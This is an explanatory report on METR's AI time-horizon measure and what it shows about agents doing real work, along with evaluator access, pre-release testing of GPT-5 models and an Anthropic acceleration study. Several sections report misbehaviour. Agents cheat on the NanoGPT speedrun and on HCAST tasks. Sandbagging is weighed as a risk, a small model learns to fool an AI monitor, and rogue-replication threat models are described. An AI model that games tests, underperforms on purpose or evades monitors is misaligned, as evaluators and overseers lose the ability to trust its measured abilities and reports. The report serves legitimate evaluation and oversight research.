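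## Does a longer time horizon mean AI can do longer real work?

Agents with longer time horizons handle longer pieces of real work, but much shorter ones than their time horizons suggest. By early 2026, the best agents could complete many of METR's day-long programming tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. When METR announced the measure in March 2025, it wrote that it was unclear how rising capabilities corresponded to real-world impact, and it has since run several studies to find out.

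### Clean tasks and messy work

The 2025 paper lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin cites them in criticizing it. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much judgment it needs. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource carefully, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. The agent's surroundings change only if the agent changes them. Lee adds that people at work sometimes don't know what needs to be done, change their goals along the way, and disagree about whether the result is good.

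The munge_data task is to write a program that converts files from one format to another. In a real job, the same task might also involve asking a colleague which format the next program needs, discovering that some of the example files are out of date, and taking care not to overwrite the only copy of the records. These steps wouldn't add much to the time an experienced employee needs, but an agent could fail at any of them.

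METR tried to measure the effect of "messiness" by giving each of its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks one point for each of 16 features of real work, such as irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes during the task, or no clear statement of how the result will be judged. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

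Models' success rates fell below what task length predicted by about 8 percentage points for each point of messiness. For an agent with a slope of 0.5 that succeeds at 80% of tasks of some length, three extra points would lower its success rate to 56%, the same drop as making the tasks five times longer. The estimate can't hold over the whole scale, because nine extra points would take the same agent almost to zero.

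METR also found that models had improved at about the same rate on the messier half of its tasks as on the cleaner half. This is the best early evidence that messiness lowers models' performance without slowing their improvement. But even the messier half was cleaner than most jobs, so the finding doesn't rule out slower progress on work that would score 10 or 12 for messiness.

A separate problem is that time horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers, who lack the context that people familiar with the work have. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as its maintainers did. METR compared only a handful of issues, so the ratio could be quite different elsewhere.

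A task's length alone doesn't always stop an agent from completing it. Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a processor), or moved a very large game to a new system. Such projects would take people weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than a simple reading of the agents' time horizons would have suggested. Cotra calls these tasks "very well-specified". Public standards define what a browser or a compiler must do, and an agent can check its work against existing tests. An agent may therefore fail at an afternoon's work that nobody has fully described, even if it can manage a fully described project that would take a person a month.

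### Experienced developers, with and without AI

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a short online summary, reports METR's two best-known findings, that time horizons grew exponentially for six years but that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower.

METR measured the slowdown in a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on those projects anyway, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

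The finding is easier to reconcile with the time horizons when the trial's tasks are measured the same way, by how long they would take someone new to the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The tasks took about two hours on average for developers who knew the code well, but at the ratios METR found in its own software, a newcomer would have needed between 10 and 36 hours. The work was therefore far too long for the model to do alone, and the developers lost time prompting it, waiting for it and correcting its mistakes.

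The trial's result is now dated. METR began a second trial later in 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models do materially speed developers up. The raw figures were weaker than that conclusion, since neither by itself rules out no effect. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

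METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured, because some developers refused to join a study that might make them work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to 14%.

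Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR therefore now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Its explanation of the selection is convincing about the direction of the error but does not give its size, so the 2026 data support the claim that developers work faster with AI but cannot show how much faster.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

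A program can check that code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether others can read and maintain it. In March 2026, METR measured how much difference this makes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. An agent passes if its change to the code satisfies the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them.

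Project maintainers turned down about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and broken project conventions as the reasons. Maintainers can also be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR had them review changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and METR's estimate of one half accounts for this.

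This is direct evidence that automatic scoring overstates how much finished work an agent produces, but weaker evidence about what agents could do with a little help. A human contributor whose change is rejected usually reads the comments and tries again, which the agents could not do. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025. Still, the results suggest that the share of problems an agent can handle for a maintainer is roughly half its score on this benchmark.

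### What the same money buys

A time horizon also doesn't account for cost or for how good a passing solution is. Two agents that pass a task get the same credit even if one used a hundred times as much computing power or produced a much better solution. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that addresses both problems. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the measure compares how much improvement an AI agent and a human expert achieve for the same spending. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then run out of good ideas, while people continue to make progress. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two have achieved equal improvements. The agent is better value than the expert on smaller budgets and worse value on larger ones.

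METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods suggested that a person needs roughly 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

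The agents started from the March 2026 record, which was already very hard to beat, and could each spend up to $10,000 on computing power and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speedup.

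The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, the budget at which the best agent and a person would each have made training about 1.3% faster. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of effort into the speedrun, so even the best agent was competitive with people only up to about 1% of that amount. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, and he singled out one of GPT-5.5's as clever, but he described most of the rest as adjusting settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

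This result is surprising because the speedrun is close to ideal for an agent. The goal is a single number, a computer can check it in minutes, and the code is public. Yet agents that could do many hours of ordinary software work added little once the easy gains were gone. This is partly because people had already spent nearly two years improving the code and had used up most of the obvious ideas. METR also had not tested the strongest models then available, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

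The agents also worked alone, whereas researchers normally decide when to use an agent and when to step in. A person with an agent might do better than either alone, though in some of METR's earlier work the combination did worse than people without one. The expenditure horizon therefore doesn't measure how much agents speed up the researchers who use them.

### Tasks that need judgment

For its November 2026 evaluations, METR added tasks that have no automatic check. Kinniment and colleagues were interested in capabilities that would matter for automating AI research, and much of that research involves choices that nobody can score quickly, such as which direction to pursue.

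Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used similar material in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks including a set of conceptual arguments and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun (METR, 2026).

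Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than being useful in practice, for example if it marks a competent design that METR still wouldn't want to run. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so the evidence doesn't support calling the designs "borderline useful". The safest reading is that the models improved noticeably in a year but still produced nothing METR's staff considered useful.

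Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the evaluations, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A change in rating from "clearly below" to "borderline above" does not give a doubling time. METR could time people on the same tasks, but success would still depend on who judged the designs and how strictly, so a different panel next year could change the result even if the models stayed the same.

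OpenAI's researchers describe a similar limit in their own work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another believed he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

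### Success rates inside OpenAI

The most direct evidence about real work comes from AI companies' records of what their own staff ask agents to do. OpenAI published the first detailed account of this kind, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. A November successor with the same title has more detail and covers more months. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

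Success rates vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. METR's time horizons are longest in software engineering, yet some of the lowest rates at OpenAI are for writing software.

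Agents that fail this often can still be valuable. The median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices in October, and more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers need some caution, since the developers in METR's first trial felt faster when they were slower. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

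### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and technologist Naam uses these records to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading about current AI. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google, which published similar data when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, he calculates about nine minutes. He then uses the link between the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's results to predict the 80% time horizons of these companies' models. The predictions are 33 times his calculated figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

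Multiplying the figures back gives predictions of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. Both are longer than anything METR had measured when its old tasks ran out, since Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. Part of the gap could therefore come from errors in the predictions. They can't explain all of it, because OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

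The difference in context probably explains a large part of the gap. METR's hours measure how long a newcomer would take, and METR found that newcomers to its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are closer to the time their own experienced staff would take, adjusting by that ratio would reduce a gap of 33 times to between about two and seven, and a gap of 41 times to between about two and eight. Naam puts the difference at up to ten times, and he is right that this doesn't cover the whole gap. But a few points of messiness could have an effect at least as large as what remains.

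Choosing an 80% success rate also makes the comparison very sensitive to bad tasks. METR checks that at least one person has completed each task from its instructions, whereas a busy researcher may give an agent a request that is ambiguous or impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.5, that would shorten its 80% time horizon by a factor of nearly seven, but its 50% time horizon by a factor of only about 1.6. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, so his 16 minutes already includes a correction. How large the correction should be is uncertain, and a small error in it would change the 80% time horizon a lot.

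The time horizon is still a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised in a particular job. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a task has to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, so Naam's estimate of minutes is more useful to them than METR's estimate of hours.

### Is the gap constant?

A constant gap would delay agents' ability to do long real tasks but not prevent it. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if real work followed METR's doubling time of 131 days, agents would need about 22 months to reach the level that benchmarks predict for them today. With a doubling time of 196 days, they would need 2.7 years. Naam accepts this arithmetic and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% time horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts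 implied.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a longer period. If tasks in each range typically fall near its middle (about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), METR's formula can convert each month's pair of rates into time horizons. The slope can be fitted separately for each month, or the average of the two slopes can be used for both months.

| Time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
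|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 50%, same slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4.1 times |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 80%, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1 times |

At a 50% success rate, the time horizon on real work kept up fairly well with the horizon predicted from benchmarks. It doubled every three and a half to five months, close to METR's recent trend, which amounts to growth of 2.6 to 4 times in seven months. According to the ixbt.com article, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, that rise predicts growth of 3.8 times in seven months. The gap between the predicted horizon and the horizon on real work therefore either stayed about the same or widened by less than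 half.

The estimated growth in the 80% time horizon depends on the slope. The time horizon barely moved when each model had its own slope, which fits Naam's claim, but it grew fourfold when all models shared one, and the gap didn't widen. METR found that a shared slope best predicted its own results, which favours the faster growth. But OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, and calculating an 80% time horizon from tasks of two to eight hours is a long extrapolation. Success rates on short tasks are better evidence, so the slow growth Naam describes from June to October can't be dismissed. However, that covers only four months, and Google has published data for just one period, which can't show a trend.

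All of these growth rates are uncertain because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as they gain confidence, and overstate it if they learn to avoid what agents do badly. Suppose half of the tasks were monitoring training runs, at 79% success, and half were writing code to run finished models, at 25%. The overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 63% with no improvement in the agents. A shift of that size could account for about half of the rise from 23% to 46%.

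The data therefore don't support Naam's statement that the gap widens every month, but they don't show that it is constant either. The difference matters to anyone using the trend to predict when agents will reliably do a full day's research. If the 80% time horizon at OpenAI kept growing at the slowest rate in the table, closing a 33-fold gap would take about eight years, compared with 22 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

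## What can be measured through an API, and what does access before release add?

METR did not need special access to find the trend it announced in March 2025. GPT-2's weights had been public for years, and Kwa and colleagues ran the other models through the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had released all the models by the time METR published the trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated that generating the models' answers took roughly 50,000 hours of computing on an H100, the chip most AI companies used at the time. That would cost about $125,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour, though API prices also include the developer's margin. Another group with that much money could have tested the same models, but it would have lacked METR's tasks and human baselines.

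METR often had the companies' help with its evaluations. *Featured Research*, METR's dated list of its work, marks each evaluation as either a partnership or having no company involvement, and it lists those of GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as partnerships. METR still published its evaluation of GPT-4o nearly three months after the model came out, and that of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months after. But it published its evaluation of o1-preview on the day of release, 12 September 2024, so it must have had the model earlier. If METR had bought access that day and published a few weeks later, the model's point on METR's chart would have been in the same place, because METR plots each model at the date its developer announced it.

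METR doesn't need a developer's permission to evaluate a model with public weights. It evaluated DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models without the companies' involvement. Nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded, so METR could test these models again in ten years.

### The costs of depending on an API

A developer can withdraw a commercial model at any time, and then nobody outside the company can test it again. This is why METR had to use substitutes for the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and one reason it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for TH1.1. METR ran the first GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired them, but it used Vivaria, its old software, and cannot repeat the runs with Inspect.

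The first GPT-4 matters because the trend line from 2023 starts with it. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of six minutes with Vivaria and five with Inspect. If switching from Vivaria to Inspect would have lowered the first GPT-4's time horizon by the same proportion, from 3.5 minutes to 2.9, the doubling time between it and Claude Opus 4.5 would be 145 days instead of 151. This difference is small, but METR can no longer check whether the actual effect is larger. Model withdrawals could also limit comparisons between TH1.1 and the newest task set, TH2.

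Using an API also means sending METR's private tasks to whoever runs the model. For a model with public weights, METR can choose a host that doesn't store what it receives, a policy called zero data retention. For a commercial model, whether the tasks are stored depends on what the developer offers.

The developer also decides how the API works. OpenAI's Responses API, which METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, did not let users request several answers at once. METR's scaffold therefore used more tokens for each action, and METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had allowed. The model's performance improved little beyond five million tokens, so the change probably had little effect on the time horizon.

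A more serious problem is that some APIs hide the model's reasoning. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that she was not really worried about a model planning to look weak while evaluators could read everything it wrote before it answered. The only thinking they couldn't see was the computation behind each token, which she considered too limited for such a plan. But a model that writes 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning could recognise one of METR's tests, remember that METR looks for dangerous capabilities, and decide to do badly. This behaviour, called sandbagging, would make the measured time horizon too short, and an evaluator with only a customer's access would see an ordinary failure.

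Finally, evaluators cannot use public API access to measure models that a developer has not released. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had similarly capable models for 60 days before the release. Sixty days of progress makes a time horizon 37% longer if the doubling time is 131 days, and 60% longer if it is 89 days. Those differences are well within the confidence intervals for individual models, but a developer could keep a model to itself for much longer, and the public chart would not show it. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, so testing at release is an inadequate way to manage risk.

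### Early access before GPT-5

METR was already evaluating unreleased models when it was a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and it published its evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. The time horizon measure did not exist yet, and the team instead tested whether a model could get money and computing power and copy itself to new machines. It tested an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI launched, and could not fine-tune the model to see whether extra training would bring out more ability. The arrangements were informal, and the companies did not commit to providing access again.

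By early 2025, METR was using pre-release access to estimate time horizons. It published an estimate for GPT-4.5 on 27 February, the day OpenAI released the model and three weeks before METR announced the measure. According to the Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's note, GPT-4.5's time horizon was between those of GPT-4o and o1. METR had used a scaffold optimised for o1, so it may have underestimated GPT-4.5.

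OpenAI also gave METR some information about its internal results for GPT-4.5, which METR could not have obtained from the API on the day of release. Until then, early access had mostly meant using the model sooner. METR found that the information helped it interpret its observations, and called checking developers' internal results a promising form of outside oversight.

### GPT-5

METR went further with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, said on the forum LessWrong that METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, so it probably had the model by late July. It tested gpt-5-thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering.

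METR assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better successor, could lead to a catastrophe by either of two main routes. In the first, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. In the second, which METR calls rogue replication, AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently and prevent people from shutting them down. METR also considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work at OpenAI. It found all of this very unlikely, even for later models, as long as the next improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this condition was close to circular, because it assumed the next models would not be much more capable. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it used a fixed period of six months instead.

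The time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes supported METR's conclusion only if GPT-5 had been trying to succeed. To check this, METR used a language model as a monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. METR reported in its summary of that summer's work that this review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

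METR had some evidence that this kind of review works. In a study published the day after GPT-5's release, it gave models questions they could not answer without a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice that the model had used it. If a model needed written reasoning to work out how to fool its evaluators, a monitor could probably detect that too.

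Training can undo this, however. In its next update, METR reported that a small model trained against an AI monitor could learn to fool it. The monitor was based on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 25 times larger than the small model. So if OpenAI had penalised GPT-5 in training for writing down suspicious thoughts, the absence of such thoughts in its reasoning would prove very little. METR could not tell from the model whether this had happened, so it had to ask OpenAI.

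### The assurance checklist

METR put its questions to OpenAI in what it called an assurance checklist. OpenAI's answers for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements and its review of the model's reasoning were not misleading. The published evaluation left out some details and exact wording, but three months later METR gave a fuller summary of the answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
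|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering with evidence | Its abilities fitted the trend for the computing power used in training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
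| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it do security-critical work without some human oversight |
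| METR's forecast for the next six months was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about it |

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Some of the wording also leaves room for problems. A developer could put no "direct" pressure on a model's reasoning and still affect it indirectly, for example by rewarding answers that happen to follow harmless-looking reasoning. A developer that says it has no particular reason to expect a problem may also not have looked for one.

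The answers still have some value, because a company risks more by lying in a specific written answer to an evaluator than by saying nothing when nobody has asked. The answer about internal tools is particularly useful for the time horizon, because an evaluator with only API access can't be sure that the developer's staff don't have a much better scaffold. But all of this evidence comes from the company being assessed, and METR could not check it.

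### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's published account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little time early access can give evaluators. METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training, on 4 November 2025. It received a second on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that this one was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its findings on 14 November and published on 19 November, the day OpenAI released the model.

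METR could read the model's reasoning from 5 November, but only through a connection without zero data retention. This probably explains why it read none of the reasoning on HCAST, where most of the tasks are private. Instead, METR looked at 81 attempts at other tests:

- 31 were at RE-Bench tasks.
- 20 came from a set of tests of how well a model can plan to subvert the people overseeing it.
- 30 were at scenarios in which a model can commit blackmail, leak information or let an executive die. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max never did any of these things, and neither had GPT-5.

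METR's staff read the reasoning from the 30 scenarios and used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check the other 51 attempts. The monitor flagged seven attempts as possible sandbagging, but the staff read those and judged them all false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

If the model had sandbagged in a fifth of its attempts, and the monitor caught 79% of cases, the chance of finding none in 51 attempts would be roughly 0.02%. If it had sandbagged in 5% of them, the chance would be roughly 13%. The check is therefore good evidence against frequent sandbagging but weak evidence against occasional sandbagging. This conclusion also depends on the model behaving the same way on HCAST and on real sandbagging looking like the artificial examples. METR itself described its evidence on this as weak.

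The reasoning was also sometimes hard to follow. In one attempt, it included a concern that a solution might be invalid because of "code illusions", a phrase with no standard meaning. METR had seen similar language from GPT-5. If a model's reasoning becomes even less like ordinary English, reading it will be a less useful check.

METR did not need the hidden reasoning to find cheating on its main tasks. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also examined failed attempts and found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. With those tasks left out, the estimate was 3 hours 28 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 5 hours 15 minutes if it counted as success. These adjustments changed the time horizon more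 than anything METR reported finding in the reasoning, and an evaluator with ordinary API access could have made all of them after the release.

### A forecast for the next six months

A new model could be dangerous inside the company before its release, so METR tried to put an upper limit on the time horizon of any model OpenAI might have by April 2026. It used bootstrapping to generate many plausible pairs of values for the growth rate of time horizons for OpenAI's models and the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected each pair forward from 60 days before that model's release, to allow for models OpenAI might already have had. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours and 25 minutes, but METR set the limit at 20 hours because other reasonable methods gave different answers. It judged that a model below that limit would still be too unreliable to speed up AI research tenfold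 or to survive on its own against people trying to stop it.

OpenAI had told METR nothing on the subject when METR chose the figure of 60 days. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Only a developer could have provided this information, but readers cannot see it and have to trust METR's judgement of it.

Progress in the months after November was close to METR's worst case, which METR had considered aggressive. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours by METR's first estimate and about 12 hours after a correction in March. The comparison is loose because the forecast covered only OpenAI's models and METR made it with TH1, which gives recent models lower values than TH1.1. METR had also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power would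 invalidate the forecast.

### Who pays, and who can stop publication

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Barnes acknowledged on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Several developers also let METR use their models for free in research unrelated to any evaluation. When she wrote, METR was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, but it now refuses these too. METR says its income includes a small contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models.

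Early access probably puts more pressure on METR than the free tokens for a single evaluation do. If all 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on HCAST and RE-Bench had used the full 32 million tokens, the total would have been 12.3 billion, which would cost about $123,000 even at a high price of $10 per million. METR could easily pay that from its donations, though its other research may use far more tokens. But no developer has to sell METR early access at any price, and one that disliked METR's conclusions could choose not to invite it back.

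METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve what METR published. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. Sato wrote that METR had removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about the interim report from the GPT-5 evaluation. He wrote that these removals did not affect the conclusions.

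OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Reassuring conclusions are less informative when the company could have blocked alarming ones. OpenAI apparently did not use this power, but METR is the only source for this. A future evaluation with more alarming findings would be a harder test of the informal understanding.

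OpenAI had much less power to block publication of the time horizon than of the risk assessment. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, so once OpenAI released a model, METR could publish its time horizon even if OpenAI objected. OpenAI could have blocked only the findings based on the hidden reasoning and the answers to the checklist.

METR also keeps early results secret from most of its own staff. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see what the model writes. Its rules warn staff against betting on public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about. Outside official communications, staff should not say that no company has anything close to doing a certain task. These rules make developers more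 willing to share their models, but they also mean researchers could not hint in public that they had found an unreleased model far above the trend.

METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Did early access change the trend?

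Early access has had almost no effect on the slope of the trend line. In January 2026, METR recalculated its recent trend from TH1.1 values for 14 models, all already released. METR had replaced GPT-5's early-access value with one from the new task set. The doubling times of 131 and 89 days would be the same if METR had never seen a model before its release.

The most likely exception is Claude Mythos Preview. METR labels the model's value, at least 16 hours, as coming from an early version. If Anthropic changed the model afterwards, the chart shows a version that customers never used, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement. METR has too few long tasks to measure such a strong model precisely, and that shortage probably matters more than any difference between the versions.

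Early access changed when people learned the results. The time horizons of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were available by the time the models came out, while Grok 4's came 11 days after release, Claude Opus 4.5's almost four weeks after and Gemini 3 Pro's 11 weeks after. With a doubling time of 131 days, the longest time horizon grows by half in 11 weeks, so a late value may describe a model that is no longer the best. But METR's policy is to publish a time horizon only once the model is public, so only OpenAI got results in advance. It received the preliminary findings for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before release.

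The larger gain from access before release was confidence in the results. For GPT-5, METR could give evidence that the model had probably been trying, and that OpenAI knew of no result or tool that would overturn the measurement. This evidence mostly supported METR's conclusions about danger, since the time horizons were already in line with the trend and with other benchmarks. Part of it consisted of unverified statements from OpenAI. In June 2026, METR could read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote that it still could not use this kind of evaluation to rule out that training was teaching models to evade monitoring. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

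After GPT-5, METR decided to move from judging one model at a time to assessing the risk from each company as a whole. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received some non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its next progress report. The table covers earlier levels of access.

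| Access | What METR could measure | Example | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Time horizon, with the option of repeating the test at any later date | DeepSeek-R1 | How the developer trained the model, and what else it had |
| Public API | Time horizon of a model on sale | GPT-4o | Any hidden reasoning, and the abilities of withdrawn or unreleased models |
| Early access, with some internal results | Time horizon by release day, compared with the developer's own findings | GPT-4.5 | Whether the developer had left out anything important |
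| Early access, with visible reasoning and answers to a checklist | Signs of sandbagging, and a rough limit on the next six months of progress | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Whether the answers were true, and whether the model sandbagged occasionally |
| Access to an early version | Time horizon of that version | Claude Mythos Preview | How far the released version differed |

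## What did METR learn from working inside Anthropic?

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR based this finding on eleven weeks of extensive access to the company's internal data and staff. Outsiders cannot check much of the finding because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

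The finding is about the pace of progress, not the time horizon of Anthropic's unreleased models (the length of task they can complete).

### Three questions and eleven weeks

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further. It worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

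METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Research tends to yield less as people use up the easy ideas, and progress also depends on growing amounts of computing power, so some other input would have to grow very fast to cause a large acceleration.

The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it received. The table matches the main kinds of data to the questions they are most relevant to.

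| Question | Data METR saw | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up? | Benchmark scores of unreleased models, and past records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models | Probably to about twice the earlier rate |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Training compute, staff numbers, surveys by team, amounts of code written, spending on AI agents | Probably more than half |
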